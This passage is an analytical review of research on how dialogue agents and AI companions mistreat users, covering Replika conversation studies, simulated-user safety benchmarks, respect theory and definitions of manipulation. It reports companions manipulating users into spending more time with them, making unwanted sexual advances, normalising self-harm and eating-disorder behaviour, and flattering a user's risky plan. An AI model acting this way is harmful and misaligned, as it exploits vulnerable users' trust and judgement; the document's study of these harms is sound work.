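The study is good evidence that these kinds of treatment exist and that some people mind them. It cannot show how common the treatment is, because the researchers asked specifically for bad experiences. Some themes also rest on very few people. About five of the 80 respondents mentioned passive aggression, most of them without a concrete example, and it did not appear in the diaries or interviews. The sample included no children and hardly anyone over 60.

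Most of the messages were also scripted notifications that nobody could answer. Participants disliked false familiarity from systems they had no relationship with, and many wanted machines to behave like machines. People who choose a companion, talk to it for months and consider it a friend may feel differently.

People still complained about agents' manner after systems became able to hold a conversation. Between July and September 2024, Chandra, Naik and colleagues surveyed 283 people who had experience of mental health problems and had also had a bad psychological experience with a conversational agent. About 70% of the incidents involved ChatGPT. Their paper, *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), sorts 19 harmful behaviours into four groups, one of which covers how an agent delivers its content and includes emotional insensitivity, disrespect and excessive positivity. One participant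 who wanted help with a friendship problem found the agent so upbeat that it dismissed their main concern. Another asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the agent refused without properly explaining why.

The survey accepted only people who had had a bad experience, so its results don't measure how common such experiences are either. But users of a general-purpose assistant described some of the same covert harms as people who received phone notifications.

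### What Replika users posted

Both surveys depend on what people remembered and chose to describe. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, looked at conversations instead. They downloaded public posts from March 2017 to March 2023 on r/replika, the largest online forum for Replika users. Many posts included screenshots of chats. The researchers extracted the text with software and used its position on the screen to work out who had written it. The final collection held 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, along with the accompanying posts.

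Two researchers began with categories from existing lists of AI harms. Those lists focused on outcomes, such as financial loss, and left out behaviour such as manipulation and infidelity. The team added categories from research on human relationships, which gave 13 harmful behaviours in six groups. After hand-coding 2,000 excerpts, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, code the rest. Its agreement with the human coders on the first 2,000 was acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

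| Category | Share of harmful instances | Behaviours included |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behaviour (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | False claims about facts or about Replika itself |
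| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or trivialising drug use (4.5%) or self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on users, or suggesting that it did |

The percentages in the table are shares of the harmful instances. Of all the excerpts, 29.3% contained harmful behaviour, but this doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, because people post conversations that they find striking. The figure may also be too high for the posts. In the 2,000 excerpts that the researchers coded by hand, the share was 22.7%. A random sample of that size should have come closer to the overall figure, so GPT-4o probably applied the categories more freely than people did.

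The conversations confirm part of what Alberts and colleagues predicted. Disregard, which closely resembles their idea of dismissal, was the third most common behaviour. When one user said that their daughter had been bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to get back to work, which made the user furious. Replika also tried to influence people. It advised one user to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me", and it asked another for a necklace that they did not have enough in-app currency to buy.

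Much of the rest was cruder than the classification's examples suggest. Sexual misconduct was the second most common behaviour, after false information. Replika sold erotic role-play to paying adults, but users who thought of it only as a friend, and some who were under age, reported that it made sexual advances to them and continued after they objected. A message that some adults paid for could therefore be harassment to other users. According to Zhang and colleagues, outrage over these advances led Replika to suspend erotic role-play, which greatly distressed other users.

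The 13 behaviours do not include condescension or infantilising. Replika may rarely have treated users in these ways, but the codebook had no category for them, and users have little reason to screenshot a slightly patronising message. Excerpts of a few exchanges are also poorly suited to showing harm that builds up over time.

### Four roles in a harmful exchange

Zhang and colleagues also classified Replika's role in each kind of incident by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI was involved.

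| | AI directly involved | AI indirectly involved |
|---|---|---|
| **AI starts it** | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator | Enabler |

Replika was a perpetrator when it told a user "You're a failure." It was an instigator when it brought up drug use or self-harm and made it sound attractive, leaving any action to the user. It was a facilitator when it offered to help a user who wanted to drink excessively, and an enabler when it agreed with a user who praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler. An agent can also enable harm by failing to object.

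The surrounding conversation is especially important for recognizing enabling. Replika once encouraged a user to "just do your best" just after the user had revealed a plan to die the next day. The same reply would be kind before an exam, so a reviewer who saw only the reply would have no reason to stop it.

The roles are harder to assign than the grid suggests, because an excerpt may not show how an exchange began. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. If a screenshot started just after that, Replika would appear to have introduced the violence. Zhang and colleagues hope the roles will help determine who is responsible for a harm, so this missing context could matter a great deal.

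### Do newer systems behave better?

The Replika conversations end in March 2023, and the models behind companion apps have changed greatly since then. No later collection of real conversations has replaced them as the main source on companion harms. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *CompanionSafe* that existing datasets still rely on Replika chats from Reddit. Newer studies mostly use a language model to play the user.

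Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the live Replika app with nine simulated users. These users had conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or had an incel identity, and a clinical psychologist reviewed their descriptions. Each simulated user got acquainted with Replika before raising risky subjects. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, but the share reached 62.5% when simulated users with eating disorders discussed ways to compensate for food they had eaten.

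Replika's tone had little in common with the abuse in the earlier posts. Curiosity and caring were the main emotions in about 60% of its replies, while anger and disapproval were almost absent. The lack of disapproval was part of the problem, because Replika frequently echoed or normalised dangerous plans when it should have questioned them. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, it acted mainly as an enabler. The comparison is loose, since one study used posts that people had selected and the other used scenarios designed to be risky. Still, a companion can evidently become much more pleasant and remain harmful.

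Liao and colleagues tested ten language models in the role of companion, using the 13 behaviours from the Replika study. Another model played a user with a particular background and tried to draw out one kind of bad behaviour. On average, the companions behaved unsafely in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange and 28.1% of those with seven. Models differed widely, with seven-exchange rates of 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model. Disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity persisted even in models that were otherwise fairly safe.

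These rates measure how models behave under pressure, not what users normally encounter. The researchers chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures. The rise between one exchange and seven doesn't prove that a developing relationship weakens a model's restraint, since a longer conversation offers more opportunities to fail. But tests of single replies can miss most failures, because only about one in six of the seven-exchange conversations that went wrong did so at the first reply.

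Reusing the same categories makes studies easier to compare but also repeats their omissions. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tests language models as judges of companion safety, has very similar definitions. Neither benchmark has a separate category for condescension, so good results on them would be weak evidence about whether agents talk down to people.

### An insult the user asked for

Suppose a user asks a companion to mock his cooking, and it does. A filter for derogatory language may flag the reply, but the user has little reason to complain. Alberts and colleagues reject the view that harm resides in language itself and point out that people use derogatory terms as endearments. Some of the duties they propose also stop applying if the user asks, including the duty not to talk to users as subordinates.

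A request covers only what the person had in mind. Someone who invites jokes about his cooking has not invited jokes about his divorce, and he can withdraw the invitation at any time. One Replika user responded to unwanted physical contact in a role-play with "STOP", and Replika asked whether it should stop.

A user's request can make rude language acceptable, but some replies are wrong even when the user clearly asks for them. If a severely depressed user asks a companion to confirm that she is worthless, agreeing would be cruel. Alberts and colleagues also list a duty not to encourage harmful behaviour, with no exception for users who ask for encouragement. The replies to the simulated users with eating disorders were dangerous because they gave those users the agreement they were looking for.

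Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a remark about self-harm is a joke or a sign of distress. In one excerpt, a user talked about dunking their head into a barrel of nuclear waste. Replika replied with a pun, and the user called it the best thing it had said. Zhang and colleagues count this as trivialising self-harm. The exchange could equally be a silly joke, and referring the user to a crisis hotline might have seemed humourless or patronising. The user's earlier conversations would help to decide, but the excerpt does not include them.

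### Correct help that the user finds demeaning

Help can be accurate and well meant but still unwelcome. A nurse might ask an agent for the maximum dose of a common painkiller and get the right answer, followed by three paragraphs on reading the label and asking an adult for help. The reply would probably pass standard tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but Alberts and colleagues would recognise it as condescending. One of the duties they propose is to wait until the user asks for extra help or explanation before giving it.

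Whether the agent treated the nurse badly depends largely on what it knew. If she had mentioned her job earlier, the agent ignored a relevant fact about her. If she had not, some caution was reasonable, because the same question could have come from a frightened teenager. The nurse may be equally irritated either way, so her irritation alone does not show that the agent broke a norm.

Waiting for people to ask can also harm them, since they often do not know what to ask. A forager who asks how to cook a poisonous plant needs a warning he did not request. Alberts and colleagues include a duty to tell users about anything relevant to their choices, which can conflict with the duty to hold back. They offer their duties as prompts for thinking about a situation, not as fixed rules, and do not say which should prevail here. The seriousness of the danger obviously matters. An unwanted warning about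 a lethal dose annoys the nurse only briefly, whereas repeated reminders to take her receipt protect her from very little.

The way the agent answers can reduce the conflict. It could give the nurse the figure first, then add the main danger in one sentence, without assuming she doesn't know it. It could also ask how much detail she wants. Participants in the smartphone study complained that notifications gave them no way to negotiate how systems spoke to them. A dialogue agent can negotiate this with the nurse, provided it remembers her answer the next time she asks.

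## Whether these harms are failures of social conduct

A nurse who gets an accurate answer in a tone meant for a child has a fair complaint, but tests for toxic or false output will not register it. Alberts and colleagues want researchers to judge agents as social actors, meaning things that people respond to as if they were addressing them with intentions. Researchers would then ask how an agent treats the person it is talking to. The argument runs roughly as follows:

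1. People respond to dialogue agents as social actors, whatever they believe about them.
2. What an utterance does to a person depends on the speaker's role, the situation and their shared history.
3. Some harms therefore escape any check that looks at one output at a time.
4. How an agent treats a person matters morally, even if the agent intends nothing.
5. "Failure of social conduct" therefore describes these harms better than other descriptions do.

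Someone could accept the first four claims and still reject the fifth, perhaps because they would rather treat the harms as product defects or risks to mental health.

### Do people respond to agents as social actors?

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began testing whether people apply social rules to computers. In a seminar talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even people who knew computers well evaluated them by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". The talk's title became the name of a research programme, usually shortened to CASA.

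In its best-known experiment, from 1994, Nass's team tested whether students would be polite to a computer in the way they are to a teacher. Students tend to answer more kindly when their teacher asks what they thought of a lesson than when somebody else does. Each student studied 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer and then took a 12-question test. The program told all of them that they had got eight answers right, and it praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the session on that same computer, while ten others used an identical computer in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 on the other one. Hardly anything about the program suggested a person, as it had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I".

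In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass concluded from such results that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They argued that human brains evolved to react quickly to social cues without checking whether a person was behind them, because until recently only living creatures behaved socially. On this view, the reaction does not depend on believing that the computer has feelings. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon called such responses mindless and described people applying gender stereotypes to computers.

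The original politeness result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants at a Dutch university, following the original scripts. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. A sample of that size had a good chance of detecting even a medium-sized effect, and the original effect was very large. Experiments with ten people in each group often exaggerate the effect, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance.

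Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them, and expects the effect to disappear for chatbots too. Earlier studies with mixed results fit this idea only if the technologies are classified in a convenient way, with a lost robot that asked people for help in 2016 counted as new and a text chatbot from 2003 counted as familiar. Heyselaar also acknowledges another possible explanation, that people used to cloud storage may have assumed the two computers shared their data and so been polite on both. The ratings are compatible with this, since both groups rated the tutor about as highly as the polite group had in 1994, though it is hard to compare ratings from different countries and decades.

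The failed replication is good evidence against the claim that everybody responds socially to every computer. It is much weaker evidence about agents that hold conversations, because the experiment deliberately left out most of the cues that make an agent seem like someone. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites a systematic review by Ribino, covering systems from digital assistants to self-driving cars, which found that people do apply social norms to AI systems that show social cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically consisted of one session with a computer that followed fixed rules. They could not show how people respond to an agent that remembers them.

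People treat language models somewhat differently from how they treat each other. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of customer service conversations, in which users' opening messages were 14.5% less polite to a language model than to a human. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 3,552 people played two-player economic games. Players were less fair, trusting and cooperative when language models were involved.

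These findings show that people can tell the difference and act on it, but they concern how people treat machines. The argument about conduct depends on how people react to the way machines treat them, and someone can be curt with an agent and still feel hurt by its reply. The 1994 experiment has the same limitation, so its success or failure does little to show whether the argument is right.

Complaints from users are more direct evidence. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek cite an analysis of 500 customer reviews of chatbot apps, in which people called chatbots rude and often described them as uncomfortably supportive. In their own study, smartphone users who complained about notifications and self-checkout machines knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant to offend them, but they still tended to say the machine had been rude or patronising to them.

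*Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people's reactions to feedback depend on who they believe sent it. Forty people saw feedback about themselves that supposedly came from another participant, from ChatGPT or from a new AI capable of conscious processing. The feedback was actually random. People rated negative feedback as unpleasant and positive feedback as pleasant, with no significant difference between senders. However, they found feedback from the supposed human more arousing, and some of their brain responses to it were stronger. With only 40 participants, the study could have missed small differences in pleasantness, and random feedback on a screen is very different from a remark by a companion someone has had for six months.

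The phrase "whatever they believe about them" is therefore too strong, because beliefs about the sender seem to affect how strongly people respond. The weaker claim that many people react socially to agents that show social cues, including people who know nobody is there, is well supported. That is enough for the rest of the argument, which requires only that an agent's manner can affect the people it talks to.

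### The same words from a different speaker

The claim that the effect of words depends on who is speaking, and to whom, is much less controversial. Linguists have studied it through politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed to explain how people protect "face", the image of themselves that they want others to accept. In this theory, the right way to phrase a request depends on the power one person has over the other, the social distance between them and the size of the request. "Get me a coffee" can be friendly between siblings and insulting from a new colleague. *AI Communication Tone and Consumer Judgment* (2026) cites research showing that people judge the same wording as respectful or inappropriate depending on whether it suits the roles they infer.

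Roles also matter when the speaker is a machine. In an experiment with human-looking robots, *Impact of politeness and performance quality of android robots on future interaction* (2024) found that people were more willing to interact again with a polite robot than with a casual one. Politeness still mattered when the robot acted as an expert, but less than when it provided a service, presumably because people care more about whether an expert is right. Situations matter too. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek cite studies in which human-like cues made angry customers angrier and stressed users more stressed.

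Language models have learned much of this, but not all of it. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and models the same social scenarios and compared their replies. The models relied heavily on minimising impositions, such as by apologising for asking, even where people preferred to build rapport. Human evaluators still preferred the models' replies. Slightly distant courtesy may be welcome in a single reply but wearing over time from an agent that presents itself as a friend, and evaluators who see each scenario once cannot judge that.

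### What a check of single outputs cannot catch

If the effect of a message depends on its context, a check based only on the message will sometimes be wrong. Let *h*(*o*, *c*) be 1 if the output *o* mistreats a person in context *c*, and 0 otherwise, where the context includes the agent's role, the situation and the history. A check of single outputs is a function *f*(*o*), which returns the same verdict whenever the words are the same. If *h*(*o*, *c*₁) = 0 and *h*(*o*, *c*₂) = 1, then *f*(*o*) must be wrong in one of the two contexts.

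A developer could block all congratulations on weight loss, which would protect the user who was losing weight because she was ill but make the agent cold to everybody else. If the developer instead allows messages that are usually harmless, the agent will congratulate her too. Adjusting the threshold for blocking messages changes how often each mistake happens, but no threshold can eliminate both.

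The proof applies only to checks that lack the context. A developer can give the whole conversation to a reviewer or another language model, which could then notice the illness if the user had mentioned it. The benchmark by Liao and colleagues already evaluates conversations of several exchanges. However, even a full transcript leaves things out. Alberts and colleagues mention an agent that interrupts its user during an important activity, and the transcript may not mention that activity.

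### What it means to treat someone with respect

The argument also needs an account of bad treatment that does not depend on ill will. Alberts and colleagues base theirs on philosophers' work on respect. *Respectful Things* (Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues, 2026), which dates from 2018, had already proposed respect as a design goal for smart devices in the home. A respectful smart speaker, for example, would not read out its owner's calendar to a visitor. The paper described four kinds of respect, and a later paper by most of the same researchers discussed fourteen. Alberts and colleagues think that such a broad concept cannot explain why a particular act is wrong, so they choose one kind.

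They start from a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is a favourable view of someone's character, such as admiration for their honesty. Recognition respect means giving appropriate weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to treat them. The fact may be a social one, such as a judge's authority in court. Jurors who despise a defendant's character owe him no appraisal respect, but they still owe him a fair hearing.

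The philosopher Remy Debes describes a moralised form of recognition respect, which everyone is owed simply for being a person. He regards this idea as fairly recent and connects it with the American civil rights movement and the waves of feminism. Its best-known philosophical source, however, dates from 1785, when Immanuel Kant held that people should always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means.

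Philosophers have read Kant's principle in two ways, and both matter for agents. On one reading, respect mainly means letting people make their own choices and treating them as intelligent enough to understand what those choices involve. Doctors show this kind of respect when they ask for informed consent. Other philosophers emphasise that nobody should treat a person as an object or a lesser being. A carer who speaks to a disabled woman in a baby voice may let her make all her own choices but still fail to treat her as an adult.

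Alberts and colleagues also draw on the ethics of care, whose proponents are sceptical of universal rules and think people should respond to the particular person in front of them. This approach has influenced person-centred care in medicine, where staff try to understand a patient's own view and avoid reducing them to a diagnosis.

The concept of recognition respect suits agents because someone can fail to show it without meaning any harm. Suppose a hospital's software keeps sending vaccination reminders to parents who have told the hospital that their baby died. Nobody there wants to hurt them, but the hospital has treated them badly because it has given no weight to what they told it. People knew this kind of mistreatment long before dialogue agents existed.

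### Basic needs and the three duties

Philosophers often base respect on the dignity or inherent worth of persons. Alberts and colleagues find these ideas too contentious to build on, and turn to psychology for evidence of what respectful treatment does for people. They use basic psychological needs theory, from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's work on motivation. According to the theory, people need to feel that they act of their own volition (autonomy), that they are capable (competence), and that they are understood by and connected with others (relatedness). When those around them do not support these needs, people lose motivation and vitality, and their well-being suffers. Ryan and Deci hold that the needs work in much the same way across all ages and cultures.

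The theory implies that how someone helps matters at least as much as the result. A coach who shames a man into exercising may get him to the gym for a month, but the man is less likely to keep going than if he had come to want it himself.

Alberts and colleagues combine the philosophy and the psychology into three duties. One is to affirm a person's autonomy, which means not undermining their control over their choices or over who they are. An agent should let users weigh their options and negotiate how it helps them, and it should get permission before acting on their behalf. It should also avoid reducing them to a label. If a man has asked twice about Catholic funerals, the agent should ask whether he is religious rather than assume it.

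Affirming competence means treating the user as a capable equal. An agent should explain what it can do and what a choice would involve, in clear language whose difficulty the user can adjust. It should also let people write in the dialect they feel most proficient in.

Affirming self-worth means taking a user's experiences, thoughts and actions at least as seriously as anyone else's. An agent should remember painful subjects and avoid raising them carelessly, and it should give every user the same individual attention. It should apologise only if it can then correct its behaviour. If a woman asks an agent to stop using her former husband's surname, and it apologises but later uses the name again, a second apology is likely to annoy her more than the first.

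The duties can conflict. To avoid a painful subject, an agent has to keep a record of it, but Alberts and colleagues warn that people may feel controlled or objectified when a system constantly watches them. They suggest storing only what a person would expect the agent to remember, or what would hurt most if it were forgotten. This is sensible, but two users who have told an agent the same thing may differ in what they expect it to remember.

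The needs and duties also do not match exactly. The psychological theory includes a need for relatedness, while the corresponding duty concerns self-worth. An agent could take a woman's experiences seriously and still leave her as unconnected to other people as before. The evidence about needs also largely concerns teachers, therapists and others who deal with people face to face. This evidence makes it plausible that disrespect from an agent would do similar damage, but researchers would have to measure that separately.

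Evidence about needs can't establish a duty by itself either. It can show that condescension tends to make people feel less capable, but the conclusion that an agent should avoid condescension also assumes that people's well-being matters and that the provider is responsible for this part of it. Hardly anyone disputes the first assumption, but providers may well dispute the second.

### Feeling disrespected and being disrespected

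The duties refer to a person's *sense* of autonomy, competence and self-worth, which can be mistaken. Suppose an agent tells a man that his plan to put his savings into a friend's restaurant is brilliant, because its training rewarded praise. He feels capable and valued, but the agent has withheld information he needed for the decision and treated him as someone to please rather than someone who can cope with the truth. Conversely, a student may feel stupid when an agent tells her that her proof contains an elementary error, even though the agent has treated her as a capable adult.

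A user can therefore feel disrespected when the agent has done nothing disrespectful, or fail to notice real disrespect. A better test is whether users would still object if they knew how and why the agent had acted as it did. The investor probably would, but the student probably wouldn't once she had checked her proof.

This test also has a weakness, because people who have been talked down to all their lives may have stopped expecting better and might not object even if they knew all the facts. Alberts and colleagues take some of their clearest examples from the treatment of disabled people, where this is a real possibility. To explain what is wrong in such cases, one has to say that the person deserves better whether or not they mind. That explanation again appeals to the person's worth, which the psychology was supposed to replace.

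The claim that treatment matters without intention is therefore easier to defend in some cases than in others. When an agent's manner upsets someone, the harm is real regardless of intention. But the flattered investor has been wronged before he loses any money only if someone owed him better treatment.

### Can software disrespect anyone?

Many philosophers would say that only people can respect or disrespect anyone, because respect involves how one sees another person. On this view, an agent at most conveys the attitudes of the people who made it. The philosopher Dina Babushkina defends a version of this view in *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?* (2022), arguing that a robot cannot respect anyone but can be respectful if and only if its interactions with people reflect the respectful attitude of the humans who design and operate it.

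Alberts and colleagues reply that this makes sense for machines with scripted behaviour but not for language models, whose output designers cannot fully control. A team with excellent attitudes could still release an agent that humiliates people. They also point out that users may feel disrespected whatever the designers intended. Van Kleek and colleagues had earlier distinguished having respect from showing it. They hold that a device can show respect even if it is incapable of having it, and they see no functional difference in how it behaves.

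Experiments support the idea that users respond to the machine itself. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which should not have happened if people normally had the programmers in mind.

None of this refutes Babushkina. The experiments show whom users react to, and people can react to a messenger when the sender is at fault. Her account can also explain the case of the well-meaning team, because she requires the robot's actions to follow principles that reflect respect, and an agent that humiliates people does not follow them, however kind its designers are. She can therefore agree that the agent failed to be respectful while denying that it disrespected anybody.

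The two sides are closer than they seem, because "conduct" can describe what happened without saying who is to blame. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that something can be an agent without being one in the full human sense. In their view, chatbots have some degree of social agency because they respond to social norms and affect people's relationships, but this does not give them the capacities or moral standing of an adult. An agent can then fall short of a norm without being guilty. Any guilt belongs to people, although Van Kleek and colleagues worry that once a device has learned from its owner, it may be hard to find anyone to hold responsible.

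Symons and Abumusab also distrust ordinary intuitions about what counts as an agent, since companies can profit from products that exploit those intuitions. This is another reason not to treat a user's impression of being respected as conclusive.

### Does talk of conduct make agents seem like people?

Calling an agent tactless or dismissive may lead people to think of it as a person. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that the way people refer to robots shapes their relations with them. *On Talkwithability* (2022) reports his view that addressing a robot as "you", instead of talking about it as "it", helps to turn it into a "quasi-other". If he is right, researchers who complain about an agent's manners might strengthen the illusion that it is a person, which leaves users open to harm.

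Researchers' choice of words probably matters much less than the product itself, which calls itself "I" and asks about the user's day. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek note that companies market social robots as "your next family member". People also talk about how an airline or a tax office treated them without imagining that it has feelings. Van Kleek and colleagues point out that someone can believe machines should treat people like people without believing that people should treat machines like people.

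Judging agents by their conduct can also be a reason to make them less like people. Alberts and colleagues suggest that in some areas the most respectful design would replace conversation with menus and buttons. These let users see their options at a glance and choose without worrying about what another social actor thinks of them. For example, a bank could let customers close an account through a plain form instead of a chatty assistant that might ask them to stay.

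The objection is more serious when it concerns blame. "The companion was cruel to him" sounds complete, but it leaves out the provider, which set the companion's instructions and decided what it would remember. Writers who use the language of conduct should therefore keep mentioning the provider.

### Could "harmless" already cover these cases?

Alberts and colleagues object that researchers apply the criteria "helpful, honest and harmless" mostly to the content of outputs. A defender of the criteria could reply that they can also cover conduct. An agent that congratulates a sick woman on losing weight has harmed her, one that pretends to care is not honest, and one that gives unwanted explanations is not helpful. On this reading, researchers need to apply the criteria better, and a separate ethics of conduct would add little.

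Most of the examples in Alberts and colleagues' classification of harms would count as unhelpful, dishonest or harmful if the person judging them knew the full context. If developers already consider that context when they apply the criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the dispute is mostly about what to call these harms.

But someone who applies the criteria in context still has to decide what counts as help from a tutor, or how much candour a friend owes. An agent that does a pupil's homework is "helpful" in one sense, but it should not do so because of what tutors are for. A contextual reading therefore relies on standards of conduct to define the three words.

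Some mistreatment also fits the criteria poorly even in context. Suppose an agent explains things more simply to women than to men. Each woman gets a correct and useful explanation, and none of them knows that men get a fuller one. It is more natural to say that the agent fails to treat women as the equals of men than to stretch "harmful" to include this.

### One evening under five descriptions

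An example helps to compare conduct with other ways of describing the same events. Suppose Daniel has talked to a companion app almost every evening for four months. Early on, he told it that he had stopped drinking and that his brother had helped him. One Friday he writes that he is thinking of missing his brother's birthday dinner. The companion replies that it would love to have him to itself tonight, and that he should pour a glass of wine and tell it about his week.

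| Description | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Content harm | Very little, unless a filter flags every mention of alcohol | Everything that depends on Daniel's history |
| Defective product | The wine, if the app was supposed to remember that he had stopped drinking | The encouragement to stay in, if the app is working as designed |
| Addictive design | The pull towards another evening in the app | The wine, which does little to keep him there |
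| Mental-health risk | The danger of relapse and of growing isolation | The way the companion treated him, if he laughs it off and goes to the dinner |
| Failure of social conduct | Both suggestions, as things that a companion who knew his history should not have made | How likely a relapse is, and why the app produced the reply |

Describing a companion as a defective product helps engineers know where to look and connects with product liability law. It also reflects what many users want first, a system that works. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026) states its main finding in its title, though earlier research on polite robots had produced mixed results. But a defect is a departure from what a product should do, so somebody has to decide what a companion should do for a man who has stopped drinking, and an engineer cannot find that in the code.

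Van Kleek and colleagues distinguish reliance from trust. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it fails to ring, whereas people who trust someone can feel betrayed when that person lets them down. Daniel confided in the companion because it seemed like something he could confide in. If its reply upsets him, he is unlikely to feel as he would about a broken clock. Whether betrayal is a fitting response to software is debatable, but the provider invited Daniel's trust.

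The term "addictive design" emphasizes the provider's motives more than the language of conduct tends to, but it treats time spent in the app as the main problem. A thoughtless remark can hurt someone who uses an agent for only ten minutes a month, and an agent that urged Daniel to go to the dinner would have treated him well even if he came back every night to talk.

A clinician would reasonably care most about whether Daniel drinks. Describing the exchange as a mental-health risk lets researchers estimate how often such replies lead to injury and which users are in most danger. But it makes the quality of the reply depend on what happens afterwards. If Daniel ignores the suggestion, no injury follows, but he still has a reason to complain about what the companion told him. The description is also of little help with healthy users, such as the nurse, who was in no danger from the agent that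 talked down to her.

Only the description in terms of conduct explains why both suggestions were wrong for the same reason, and why the identical message might charm a user who likes wine and has no plans. But it gives no probabilities or causes, and people can disagree about what a companion owes a user. More than one of the five descriptions can also apply to the same case. For example, a surgeon who ignores a patient's questions and operates on the wrong knee has been both rude and negligent, and the hospital has to address both failures.

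The claim that these harms are "best described" as failures of conduct is true when the aim is to explain what went wrong between the agent and the person, even though the words alone look innocent. It can mislead people who are setting priorities. If a companion encourages a user to kill himself, the fact that he may die matters more than the fact that the companion has broken the norms of its role.

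## Manipulation inside an ongoing relationship

When Daniel wrote that he might miss his brother's birthday dinner, his companion replied that it would love to have him to itself. The reply ignored what he had told it about his brother, and it may also have been manipulative. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, including whether the manipulator must intend anything and whether the influence must be hidden. Both questions are important for dialogue agents, because an agent may have no intentions and the user can see a plea to stay.

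### Hidden influence, induced mistakes and indifference

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons the person can evaluate. Coercion leaves the person only one sensible option, but they usually know somebody is forcing them. Lying is manipulation under this definition, and so is secretly playing on someone's guilt.

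Open guilt-tripping is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who do it have usually tried and failed to hide their strategy. On their view, someone who notices the strategy can take it into account when deciding. This seems too optimistic about close relationships. A man may see exactly what his mother is doing when she sighs that she will spend Christmas alone, and still change his plans.

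A definition of manipulation as hidden influence also has to specify what is hidden, as Klenk (2024) notes in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. If it is the last, any unlabelled AI-written message would be manipulative. Users can see a companion app's message asking them to stay but may not think about the provider's interest in longer sessions, so whether the message is manipulative depends on which of these has to be hidden.

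Other writers treat concealment as typical of manipulation but not essential to it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covert influence will on average be more manipulative, but sees problems with tying the two closely together. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as "often" covert and puts more weight on the exploitation of emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities.

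The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fit their situation less well, for example by getting them to believe something false or feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. The definition does not require concealment, because guilt can be misplaced even if the victim knows who caused it. Frightening someone about a real danger is not manipulative on this definition, because the fear fits the situation. Noggle judges fit by what the influencer believes, so a woman who sincerely but wrongly thinks an aeroplane is unsafe does not manipulate her friend by frightening him out of boarding it.

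Klenk prefers what he calls the indifference criterion. On this view, manipulators choose a method of influence because it works, and do not care whether it reveals any reasons to the person they are influencing. A salesman who tells customers the truth only when it sells is therefore manipulating them, even if he happens to be truthful all day. He doesn't have to hide anything or want his customers to make a mistake.

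This criterion may cover too much. Dressing up for a job interview is neither persuasion nor coercion, but it doesn't look like manipulation either. Klenk borrows this example from Noggle to show that not all influence between the two is manipulation. Yet many candidates choose a suit purely because it makes a good impression, so his own criterion seems to count dressing up as manipulation.

| Definition | Intention required | Can an agent trained for engagement meet it? |
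|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | To influence someone covertly | Only through its provider, unless the agent itself has intentions. Open pleas do not count |
| Induced mistake | To make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fit worse | Only through its provider, unless causing the mistake is enough |
| Indifference | To influence someone, by whatever works | Yes, if training can give an agent an aim |

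Susser and colleagues consider loss of autonomy the deepest harm of online manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that it would take empirical evidence to show that manipulative technology causes this loss. Showing that an agent has manipulated someone under the definitions therefore doesn't show how much damage it has done.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

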